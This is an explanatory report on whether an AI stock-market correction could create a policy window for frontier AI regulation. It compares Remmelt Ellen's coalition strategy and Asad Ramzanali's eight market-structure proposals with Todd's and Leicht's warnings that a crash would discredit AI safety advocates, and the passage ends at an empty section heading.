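# An AI market correction as a window for frontier AI governance

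## What an AI market correction is and why it might affect regulation

A market correction is a fall of at least 10% in share prices from a recent high. In an AI market correction, the shares of companies that build AI, or supply its chips and data centres, lead the fall. A few very large companies pay for most of the work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those companies might build more slowly and have less influence on politicians if investors gave them less money.

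For that reason, some people who want stronger rules for frontier AI (outside testing, licensing, limits on training, liability for harm) see a crash as the best chance to get them. In *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Remmelt (2025) called a crash "our best bet for restricting AI". Others expect a crash to discredit warnings about AI, or to bring deregulation and a government rescue of the industry. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "bust" for three different events.

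### Prices, spending and belief

An AI market correction can involve a fall in share prices, a sustained fall in spending on AI chips, data centres, research and staff (an investment bust), or a loss of belief that AI will go on improving quickly. Most writers who discuss an AI "crash" mean a steep fall in prices together with an investment bust, but any of these events can happen without the others.

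Prices depend on more than beliefs about the technology. In the standard formula that Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, apply to AI companies, a company's value is the sum of its expected free cash flows, with a discount for the wait:

V = FCF₁/(1 + r) + FCF₂/(1 + r)² + FCF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Free cash flow (FCF) is the cash a company has left after running costs and investment, and r is the yearly return that investors require. When interest rates rise, r tends to rise and V falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5% a year and about $51 at 7%. Heavier investment also cuts FCF in the near term, so a company's shares can drop because it is building more.

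When the big technology companies reported results in late October 2026, their share prices and spending plans did not move together. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value, or $500 billion, in a day after its revenue and earnings missed forecasts. Revenue at its cloud-computing division had more than doubled, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the company kept its plan to spend $195–205 billion in 2026. Amazon's shares fell about 7% while it repeated a plan to spend $220 billion. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours, although it had spent less in the quarter than analysts predicted and cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The companies announced these plans with their results, before investors had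 reacted, so the episode is a poor guide to what they would do in a long slump.

Share prices and spending can both fall while people still believe that AI is progressing. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled far costlier ones. Investors sold because capable AI suddenly looked cheaper to build, not because progress seemed to have stalled. Spending could also fall if efficient frontier models need fewer data centres, a possibility that Croucher (2026) raises in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

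Companies can also keep spending on AI after they lose faith in it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that in November 2026 the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven big technology companies do not record as debt in their accounts. These include leases that have yet to start and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. A company that lost faith in AI would still owe much of that money, and its shares might hold up for a while if its existing products sold well.

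### How companies pay for AI

The sums have grown very quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put more than $210 billion into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald tracked their plans for the whole year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in July 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
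|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres, at first paid for construction mostly out of profits. In a discussion hosted by Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dated the shift to borrowing to 2025. The software company Oracle had signed a huge contract to supply OpenAI with computing power and would have to borrow to fulfil it, because it lacked the cash of its larger rivals. By 2026 those rivals were short of cash too. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that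 free cash flow had turned negative at most US hyperscalers.

Much of the borrowing is indirect. A hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that someone else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record a lease as a liability until the building comes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana was financed in roughly this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a joint venture, and the debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments by mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets.

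Suppliers are another source of money. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which spends the cash on the investor's chips or computing time. The supplier's revenue rises, but the supplier has funded part of the demand itself. The stakes can also raise suppliers' profits. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, book gains when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rises in value. In a downturn, a troubled developer would buy less from its suppliers, and their stakes in it would lose value.

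Fears of a bubble grew along with the spending. Wang and Chen write a share's price as P = F + B, where F is the present value of the cash that investors can reasonably expect and B, the bubble, is the rest. Nobody can observe F. In Hendrix's discussion in November 2025, the economist Ryan Cummings of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research made a rough comparison between about $400 billion of expected yearly spending by four companies and $15–20 billion of revenue from their AI products. The journalist Brian Merchant applied a test that the scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch had developed from 58 technology booms. They look for uncertainty about how a technology will make money, companies whose fortunes depend on that technology, inexperienced investors and a story that persuades everyone to invest at once. Merchant found all four in AI.

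A year later, revenues looked much healthier. Nvidia's quarterly sales had more than doubled, to $115.8 billion, and the ECB accepted that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. But the ECB also warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices rested on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing made underlying demand hard to measure. Wang and Chen had concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it, such as speculative data-centre projects and privately held model developers. That seems the safest reading, and it allows for a repeat of the dot-com pattern, in which the internet became central to the economy after many internet companies' shares had collapsed.

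### A burst in one sector or an economy-wide crisis

Financing also affects how far a crash would spread. Cummings pointed out that if a company spends $400 billion and earns back $50 billion, its shareholders have lost $350 billion whether the money came from profits or loans. But a company that used its own profits will probably survive, while one that borrowed may go bankrupt and fail to repay its lenders.

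*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US research centre, describes two scenarios based on this difference. Both begin when investors stop expecting AI to pay off soon enough, or see better returns elsewhere. They then lend less, sell their shares or insist on lower valuations, and prices fall.

In a sectoral burst, the AI industry suffers most of the harm. Hyperscalers pay more to borrow, halt construction, lay off workers and cut research, and smaller companies that depend on their spending close. The precedent is the dot-com crash of 2000. The Nasdaq, a US share index heavy in technology companies, lost 80% of its value by October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. In Silicon Valley, 200,000 people lost their jobs, and the wider economy entered a recession in March 2001.

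In an economy-wide crash, lenders that lose money cut credit to businesses unrelated to AI. Funds and insurers may fail, households spend less, and unemployment spreads. In the 2008 crisis, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes. Ramzanali thinks AI could cause a similar crash because the industry is large and its debts are opaque. Seven technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market, and AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Many of the funds that lend to data-centre builders get money from pension savings and life insurance policies.

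Cummings expected an AI market correction to be milder than the 2008 crisis. Most Americans hold their wealth in their homes, and when house prices fell in 2008, banks' assets around the world lost value and lending froze. Cummings said a lasting fall of 20–40% in share prices would probably still cause a recession, but without that freeze. Cummings made this argument before most of the borrowing of 2026. In its November 2026 review, the ECB still described euro-area banks as well placed to absorb shocks, though it warned that losses could reach them through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. A crisis on the scale of 2008 is therefore possible, but it is not the obvious forecast.

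### Kingdon's policy window

The usual explanation for why either kind of crash might lead to new laws draws on a model that the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises his view of policy-making as closer to "solutions looking for suitable problems". Kingdon doubted that governments notice a problem and then search for the best answer.

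Kingdon pictured three streams that flow through politics more or less independently:

- In the problem stream, worsening figures, accidents and crises draw attention to some condition, and people argue over whether it is a problem that government should solve.
- In the policy stream, specialists draft and rework proposals, often with no current crisis in mind. A proposal has better chances if it is technically workable and affordable, fits the specialists' values and could win a majority.
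- In the political stream, elections, parties, interest groups and the public mood determine what politicians are willing to back.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. It opens when a crisis strikes or when the government or the national mood changes. A good proposal alone does not open it. The people who push their favoured proposal during a window, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", need to have it ready because attention soon moves on. Ramzanali draws the same lesson from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that Congress put together in a hurry after the 2008 crisis, and argues for debating reforms before a crash.

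An AI crash would be the kind of crisis that opens a policy window in Kingdon's model, but an open window does not guarantee that any particular policy will be adopted. People can interpret the same crash as a scandal about reckless lending, a threat to pensions, a setback in competition with China or proof that AI companies need supervision, and more facts will not settle which interpretation is right. Supporters of frontier AI rules would have to win that argument against people with other proposals. They would then need a majority to pass the rules, a step that Kingdon's original model leaves out because it covers only how an issue reaches the agenda. Policy windows are also easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report criticism that researchers use the model's terms without agreed definitions.

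### The argument in five links

The case for a crash as a window for frontier AI governance is a chain of five claims, and each has its opponents.

1. Less money slows frontier AI. Croucher, writing after a 10% weekly fall in the Nasdaq in November 2026, replies that "what is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI", and *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, another of the LessWrong posts, quotes the investment firm Sequoia Capital's view that cheaper computing would help the companies still building.
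2. The companies lose influence. People who expect a rescue answer that the largest firms have other profitable businesses, and that a government which sees AI as a strategic industry may listen to them more closely when they are in trouble.
3. Lawmakers want rules. On one opposing view a crash would make powerful AI look like hype and its critics like dupes, and on another it would push lawmakers to remove rules in the hope of reviving growth.
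4. The rules that pass reach frontier development. Sceptics expect lawmakers to choose market-structure reform instead, meaning rules on competition, ownership, finance and business models, and most of Ramzanali's own programme for regulating the industry is of this kind.
5. The rules last. Doubters expect the industry to win exemptions or repeal once prices recover and the public has turned to something else.

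The argument depends on all five claims being true. If frontier AI does not slow down, models may become too advanced for the rules while Congress is still drafting them. If the rules cover only share dealing or data-centre debt, developers can keep training more dangerous models as before. The five claims are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

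## The case for using a crash to pass new rules

Two writers have worked out in some detail how a crash could lead to new rules for AI. Remmelt Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, has appealed for funds for AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, and has worked with the protest group Stop AI. Ellen wants a broad movement that can restrict AI companies while they are short of money. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and has drafted bills for members of Congress. Ramzanali wants finished proposals ready for lawmakers. In Kingdon's terms, Ellen is preparing the political stream and Ramzanali the policy stream.

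### Ellen's plan to act while the companies are weak

Ellen first made the argument in an October 2024 post, *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, and extended it in April 2025 in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*. Ellen estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and expected investors to stop covering the losses. Executives would then be busy keeping their companies in business and would have less money and attention for lobbying. Journalists who had admired the companies would start reporting on the waste.

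That would be an opening for people who already have complaints about AI, such as artists whose work the companies copied to train models, workers, environmentalists and families of deepfake victims. Ellen argues that, for a short time, these groups and AI safety advocates could together win limits on compute, bans on scraping data from the web, worker protections and product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes. Such rules would make general-purpose models hard to develop commercially, even if few of their supporters shared Ellen's worry about human extinction.

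Ellen does not expect a crash to achieve this on its own. Groups that often oppose each other would have to agree on their demands, and they would need money and trained organisers before prices fell. She thinks AI safety advocates are badly placed to bring these groups together, because the leading ones took positions inside institutions and few have experience with coalitions or civil disobedience. She therefore urged donors to support groups that already campaign against AI and whose political views vary enough to keep the issue from dividing left and right as climate change did.

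One reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* replied that only investors would be outraged, and that they are used to losing money on failed bets. Ellen answered that the other groups were already angry and that a crash would bring their anger to the surface. That seems right, but people who are angry at AI companies may still want different things from them. An artists' union might settle for licence fees and an environmental group for cleaner power, and both deals would let work on the largest models continue. Ellen promised readers a plan from experienced organisers, which might have dealt with this problem. The plan was due to appear in the series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, but seven months later the series still had only three posts and did not include it.

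### Why Ellen would rather not wait for a warning shot

A warning shot is an AI accident or near-accident serious enough to change what the public and lawmakers think of the risk. In 2024 Ellen could think of no other opportunity as good as a crash. By April 2025 Ellen had several reasons not to rely on one:

- Nobody knows when it will happen or what form it will take.
- An accident bad enough to convince people would mean that models were already becoming able to do great harm, so campaigners would have less time.
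- AI that powerful would attract political and financial backing, and companies could promise safer versions.
- Governments might not react sensibly. Ellen's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. It has continued although some people suspect that it caused a catastrophe.

Ellen also objected to waiting until many people might die. But the advantage of acting early shrinks each year without a crash, because the models keep improving.

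Ellen concedes that a crash would make it harder to pass rules aimed specifically at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, because the public would come to doubt that AGI was possible. Ellen suggests campaigning on harms that people already see, and choosing rules that hold back powerful models whatever the reason for passing them. That could work for a cap on compute, which has the same effect whether voters wanted to save electricity or prevent a disaster. It would work less well for a rule that sends officials to test for dangers the public no longer believes in.

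### Ellen's forecasts and a lost bet

In the comments on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024), Ellen kept a public record of the odds of a large fall in AI investment together with a crash in AI companies' shares, both lasting at least three months, by August 2029.

| Date | Chance | Ellen's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80% | Spending far above revenue |
| October 2024 | 90% | None stated |
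| November 2024 | 80% | The incoming US administration's ties to tech investors |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | The speed with which tech leaders had gained influence over the new administration |
| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft's cancelled data-centre deals and cheap competition from DeepSeek |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | OpenAI's failure to produce a convincing GPT-5, and the risk of a recession |
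| 17 March 2025 | 70% | A fuller review of the evidence |

Politics caused the largest change to Ellen's forecast. Ellen admitted missing how quickly technology leaders would win over the Trump administration, which could keep AI companies in business with military contracts or subsidies. Ellen later called the cut to 40% an overreaction. But the worry also applies to the plan itself, since an administration friendly enough to AI companies to prevent a crash would probably also resist the rules Ellen hopes to pass after one.

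In April 2025 Ellen guessed that the bubble would most likely pop by 2027. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (Remmelt, 2025), Ellen offered to pay $3,125 if no crash came within a year, in return for $25,000 if one did. The winnings would go to organisers who could act quickly against the weakened companies.

A month later Ellen found a taker in Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, on different terms. As Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) explained in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

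- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

At those stakes, Ellen's side of the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of a crash above one in six. Ellen put it at about one in four and Abramovitch at about one in 25. Eleven days after announcing the bet, Ellen cut the estimate to one in eight because it was hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. At the new estimate, Ellen would lose $1,250 on average.

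In early 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that Ellen could no longer win the bet, and Abramovitch asked for payment. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times the threshold, and both developers had probably passed their thresholds for 2026 within two months.

The bet was a poor test of Ellen's main forecast, which was that investors would probably leave while most customers stayed. Ellen had wanted to bet on investment figures, such as the number of venture capital deals, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move, so they settled on revenue. The result is evidence against a collapse in demand, but investment could still fall by 2029. The big technology companies' spending plans of October 2026 showed little sign of such a fall. Fast-growing revenue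 also weakens one of Ellen's reasons for expecting investors to leave. Ellen would reply that even an unlikely crash is worth preparing for if it offers campaigners far more leverage than usual.

### Ramzanali's plan to have proposals ready

Ramzanali wants Congress to avoid another hurried law like Dodd-Frank. In an interview for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali said the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was one part of the response to 2008 that had a head start. Elizabeth Warren, then a professor and now a senator, had argued for such an agency in a journal article before the crisis, so the idea was available when Congress needed it. Debate about larger changes, such as banking services at post offices, mostly happened about five years too late. One agency is not much evidence, but its history fits Kingdon's account of how proposals succeed.

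Ramzanali says a crash is plausible but does not predict when it will come. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. Ramzanali accepts that businesses might adopt AI quickly enough to generate that revenue. Congress could also pass the proposals without a crash, if it had the political will that a crisis brings.

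There are eight proposals:

1. Restrict risky financing. Congress would ban suppliers from buying stakes in their own customers if such deals had helped cause the crash. It would also make companies disclose how they finance data centres, and stop state and local subsidies. Missouri, for example, waives all state and local sales tax for a data centre that costs $25 million and creates ten jobs.
2. Prosecute fraud under existing law. Ramzanali sees no evidence of criminal fraud so far, but notes that only one American banker went to prison over the 2008 crisis, whereas courts convicted more than 800 people after the savings and loan collapse of the 1980s.
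3. Turn stranded data centres, meaning those whose owners can no longer pay for them, into a public cloud.
4. Fund AI research with public benefits, in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting, if companies stop paying for it.
5. Protect workers. Congress would expand unemployment insurance, drop work requirements for food aid and other benefits, and limit workplace surveillance. If many programmers and designers lost their jobs, a "Digital Works Progress Administration", named after a New Deal agency, would hire them to work for federal, state and local governments.
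6. Separate the companies that develop AI from those that own data centres.
7. Regulate some digital businesses as utilities and create an agency to do it.
8. Ban business models that depend on surveillance, including advertising, prices and wages that companies tailor to individuals with personal data. Ramzanali expects AI companies to turn to these when they need revenue.

Ellen would prefer a crash confined to AI, because a general recession would make it harder to fund organisers and harder for working people to take part. Ramzanali's plan has proposals for either kind of crash, but those on unemployment would have the most support in a recession.

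### Separating AI developers from data centres

Ramzanali models the separation on the Glass-Steagall Act, four sections of the Banking Act of 1933. The act separated commercial banks, which hold people's deposits, from investment banks, so that depositors would not bear the risks of speculation. It forced J.P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. Congress repealed central parts of it in 1999.

Under Ramzanali's version, a company that develops AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, chip factories, power plants, or cloud-computing or chip-design businesses. It could still buy computing power from companies that did. Alphabet would probably keep its software and sell Google Cloud, along with its chips and data centres. Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, Azure, and Amazon would split its online shop from its cloud business, AWS. Nvidia would sell its stakes in dozens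 of AI companies, and OpenAI would leave joint ventures such as the Stargate data-centre project.

The aim is to stop excitement about AI models from leading companies to build too many data centres. Google can currently use profits from its search engine to build data centres for its own models. After a split, a model developer would have to persuade an independent cloud company that it could pay its bills, and the cloud company would have good reason to look for other customers in case the developer could not pay. Developers would also have to raise money from investors who were not their suppliers.

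Ramzanali told Hendrix that Amazon would be the easiest company to divide, since many investors already see its retail and cloud businesses as separate industries, and that Nvidia's investments would be the hardest to untangle. Historical precedents suggest any such reform would be slow. Congress passed Glass-Steagall more than three years after the crash of 1929. The US Justice Department sued to break up IBM and dropped the case 13 years later, after Ronald Reagan became president. Pressure from that case and private lawsuits still led IBM to sell its software separately from its machines, which Ramzanali credits with creating the modern software industry. A law could impose a deadline, but the companies would have until then to lobby for exemptions or repeal.

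### A public cloud and a new regulator

Ramzanali expects some of the first bankruptcies to be among "neoclouds" (smaller, often heavily indebted companies that rent out computing power) and legal entities set up to own a single data centre. Governments could buy their buildings and chips at a steep discount, perhaps in court-ordered auctions. The Energy Department's national laboratories already run large computing centres and could take over more. The National Science Foundation could then share out computing time through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Critics fear that the programme will strengthen the largest cloud companies if it buys computing time from them. Publicly owned data centres would reduce that risk. Ramzanali also warns governments not to bid up the prices of the assets.

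The proposal for a regulator begins with three markets that resemble utilities: foundation models (large models that other companies build products on), cloud computing and AI chips. Other businesses depend on them, new competitors face very high costs, and a few companies dominate. Ramzanali cites estimates that three companies receive 88% of foundation-model revenue, three receive 63% of cloud revenue, and Nvidia has up to 95% of the market for AI chips. Suppliers in each market would have to treat customers equally and make their products work with rivals' products. Cloud companies would also have to verify their customers' identities.

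The Federal Trade Commission already enforces competition and consumer law, but Ramzanali thinks detailed rules for each market need a separate agency with its own experts. It would cover privacy, competition and transparency. Ramzanali does not propose giving it the power to license the training of AI models or block the release of dangerous ones. Congress could add those powers later, which would probably be easier than creating a safety agency from scratch.

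### Which measures would restrain a dangerous model?

People who want frontier AI governance need to know which parts of each list could stop or delay a company about to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ramzanali did not write the eight proposals for that situation, and says that terrorism with AI-designed biological agents needs its own planning.

| Measure | Proposed by | Effect on a dangerous model |
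|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Ellen | Could prevent its training |
| Approval before sale | Ellen | Could prevent its release |
| Product liability | Ellen | Discourages release, but acts mainly after harm |
| Ban on data scraping | Ellen | Makes training harder and more expensive |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Ramzanali | Could show who is training large models |
| Separation of developers from data centres | Ramzanali | May reduce funding, but sets no safety limit |
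| Restrictions on financing and subsidies | Ramzanali | May reduce funding, but set no safety limit |
| Utility rules and a digital regulator | Ramzanali | None at first, though Congress could add safety powers |
| Public cloud and research funding | Ramzanali | None; they add to publicly funded AI research |
| Fraud prosecutions, worker protections and surveillance bans | Ramzanali (Ellen also wants worker protections) | Little or none |

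A compute limit caps how much computation a developer may use to train a model, or how much hardware it may run. It is the strongest measure on either list because it applies before a dangerous model exists. The cap would need regular revision, though. In the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen worried that chips would become cheap after a crash and researchers would use them to invent more efficient kinds of model. Such a model might be dangerous and still stay under the cap.

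Remmelt Ellen's proposal for approval before sale comes closest to a licence. A developer would have to design a model for stated uses, and independent auditors would check its safety tests. A general-purpose model might never qualify, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. Ellen would welcome that result. But a rule about sales would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, unless Congress wrote the law to cover more than sales.

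Product liability relies on the threat of damages, so it works best on companies that can afford to pay them. A developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. Liability could therefore be weakest just after a crash, when Ellen hopes to win it, unless the law also made developers buy insurance.

Identity checks are the part of Ramzanali's programme closest to a frontier safety rule. If cloud companies had to report very large orders for computing power as well as verify their customers, a regulator could learn of a big training run before it finished, but would still need legal authority to stop it. Separating developers from data centres might slow frontier AI by cutting off money from suppliers, but a developer with enough cash could rent as much computing power as before. Requiring equal treatment of customers could cause a safety problem, because a developer that wanted to offer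 a model with dangerous capabilities only to vetted organisations might need an exemption.

The public cloud would help university researchers who cannot afford to study large models, including those who work on safety. It could also help people build more capable models. The balance would depend on who got access and for what. Asking the government to buy idle data centres and put them back to work is at odds with hoping that a crash will slow AI down.

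### Bills that Congress already has

Lawmakers proposed both kinds of rule without waiting for a crash. On market structure, Warren called in April 2026 for "simple structural reforms" to prepare for one (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks*, 2026). In June, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described as a way to give Congress and financial regulators information about risky AI financing. Ramzanali, whose first proposal includes a similar measure, supported the bill.

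AI rules drew some Republican interest too. Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event* reports that Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, spoke at the same event as Warren. Blackburn discussed a draft law to create a single set of AI rules that would protect children and creative workers, among others, so the two senators' policy agendas overlapped less than the shared event might suggest.

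Other bills would affect frontier development directly. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a bill that would halt new AI data centres until Congress adopts safeguards on safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment. The bill combines many of the causes in Ellen's coalition and would limit the growth of compute, although companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. In July, Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) combined new rules on data centres with other AI legislation. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the package includes the first federal requirement that developers provide access to frontier models before release.

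A crash would help some of these bills more than others. Lawmakers who had just watched pension funds lose money on data centres would have an obvious reason to pass the AI Bubble Transparency Act, but a much less obvious one to demand access to unreleased models. Supporters of frontier rules might do better to attach them to a larger bill than to wait for a separate vote. Congress created the consumer bureau this way, as part of Dodd-Frank. Warner's package already covers both data centres and frontier models.

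## The case that a crash would discredit warnings about advanced AI

Attaching frontier AI rules to a larger bill works only if enough lawmakers still believe that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a crash to destroy that belief. They think lawmakers would take falling share prices as proof that AI had been overrated, and would stop listening to anyone who had warned that it was becoming too powerful.

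### Todd's warning to AI safety advocates

The writer Benjamin Todd made this argument in 2024. He thought markets underrated AI's long-term effects, and about half of his stock investments were in AI companies. But he also thought AI shares could crash for ordinary reasons. Nvidia's had fallen 60% in 2022. By his estimate, spending on AI chips would pay off only if revenue from AI software reached hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years and approached a trillion by 2030. Investors might sell if revenue failed to double in one year, even if the models kept improving.

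The public would then see people who had warned about AI as alarmists, or as dupes who had fallen for another bubble. The issue would seem less urgent, and new policies would be harder to pass for some years. Todd expected this reaction to be irrational. A halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to his own timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of capability), but it would hardly change his view of how much people should spend on making AI safe. He also expected the problems to make each other worse. Safety groups would lose donations, cuts and hostile press would hurt morale, and low morale would lead to public quarrels and more hostile press.

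Todd's precedent was the 2022 crypto crash, which hurt effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and supports much of the work on AI safety. The comparison is loose because much of that damage came from fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. AI shares can fall without a similar scandal.

His one consolation was that a crash would probably come with longer timelines, leaving more time to prepare. He advised saying publicly, in advance, that a crash was possible. He also became more wary of talking up AI's near-term capabilities, because that makes the case for safety seem to depend on them.

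### Leicht's "Bubble Politics"

Anton Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, published in August 2025 soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, explains more fully how a crash could happen while AI keeps improving. Investors have to bet on particular companies, such as chipmakers, data-centre owners and software companies, rather than on AI in general, and some of these bets contradict each other. If a few places such as the United Arab Emirates end up running AI models for the whole world, the data centres that other governments want for their own independence will lose money. If model developers keep most of the revenue, smaller companies that build products on their models will fail, and the reverse is also possible. As it becomes clear which bets will lose, investors sell them.

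That money could move to the winners, but Leicht gives two reasons why it might leave AI instead. AI companies depend on governments for permits, lenient copyright rules and large contracts. If politicians lose enthusiasm, investors worry that the companies will lose this help, so they sell, and the falling prices put politicians off further. AI also looks so much like past bubbles that nervous investors may leave at the first losses. The biggest developers would have lower valuations and somewhat less compute, but Leicht expects them to keep making progress because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres.

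AI policy experts would suffer more, because of how they earned politicians' trust. They had predicted faster progress than most people expected, and they had been right. Their proposals rest on the claim that markets and institutions underrate AI, and a crash would look like evidence that markets had overrated it. Leicht expects four consequences:

- Advocates lose credibility. To persuade politicians, they stressed the most impressive test results and investment figures and kept quiet about their doubts. Officials keep memos and notes of meetings, and will notice if the message changes. AI developers made the boldest predictions in public, so they have the most to lose.
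- Policies that favour AI lose support. The Trump administration justified faster permits and other help with a promise of economic dominance and national security. Environmentalists, copyright campaigners, critics of big technology companies and unions lost those arguments, and would now say that they had been right.
- Proposals against catastrophic risks lose support. They had few political allies to begin with, since many on the right dislike regulation and many on the left regard fast progress towards transformative AI as a Silicon Valley story.
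- Anti-AI populism becomes more attractive. Ambitious politicians on the right and left could dismiss what experts say about AI and campaign for a crackdown. Leicht thought this could become much worse by 2028, the year of the next presidential election.

If the government stopped exempting data centres from ordinary rules, supporters of frontier AI rules need not see this as a loss, because developers might then get compute more slowly.

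Leicht thought it was too late to follow Todd's advice, because sceptics would quote any new note of caution as an admission that the collapse was coming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested that there was a bubble, and Leicht thought Altman was trying to protect his own reputation and that policymakers could tell. Leicht therefore advised people who had built their reputations on bold forecasts to do nothing. If the bubble burst, they should stay out of public view for a while and return when interest revived. Even if they were right that they had never promised rising share prices, saying so would remind everyone of their forecasts.

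This advice fits badly with the idea of a policy window, which soon closes. If the experts on frontier models stayed silent during those months, the industry and its other critics would decide what the crash meant without them. But Leicht's advice applies only to people whose standing depended on aggressive forecasts. Someone who had called for outside testing because nobody knows how fast AI will improve would have no forecast to retract.

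Leicht also thought that a small market correction could help, provided that serious people kept their credibility. Politicians tend to judge AI by the latest product, but some of the largest risks come from models that developers use inside their own companies. If a market fall made AI policy depend less on product news, rules for internal use might be easier to write. Those rules would cover models that Ellen's proposal for approval before sale misses.

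### Where Leicht and Ellen disagree

Leicht and Ellen both expect a crash to make rules aimed at AGI harder to pass. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen predicted that people would "dismiss and ridicule" AI safety advocates for talking about powerful AI. She thought their message was believable when ChatGPT took off, but would not persuade people once OpenAI was losing more money than it could raise. Most of the groups that Leicht expects to feel vindicated are ones that Ellen hopes to recruit.

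Ellen and Leicht disagree about whether a victory for those groups would be a gain. Ellen would welcome their restrictions whatever the motive, but Leicht called the policy environment of 2025 "broadly reasonable" and feared that populists would disrupt it. Ellen saw little in that environment worth protecting, and so had less to fear from populists. Ellen had concluded by then that persuasion from inside institutions was failing. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and the US government was dismantling its AI Safety Institute.

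Some populist measures would slow frontier AI. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Americans voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local cases in November 2026. If enough places refused them, companies would struggle to add compute, though a few refusals would only send them elsewhere. But a coalition formed because people thought AI was a failed product could break up when AI visibly improved again, which is when limits would matter most. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest against Ellen's hope that restrictions would last.

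### How much evidence would a crash be?

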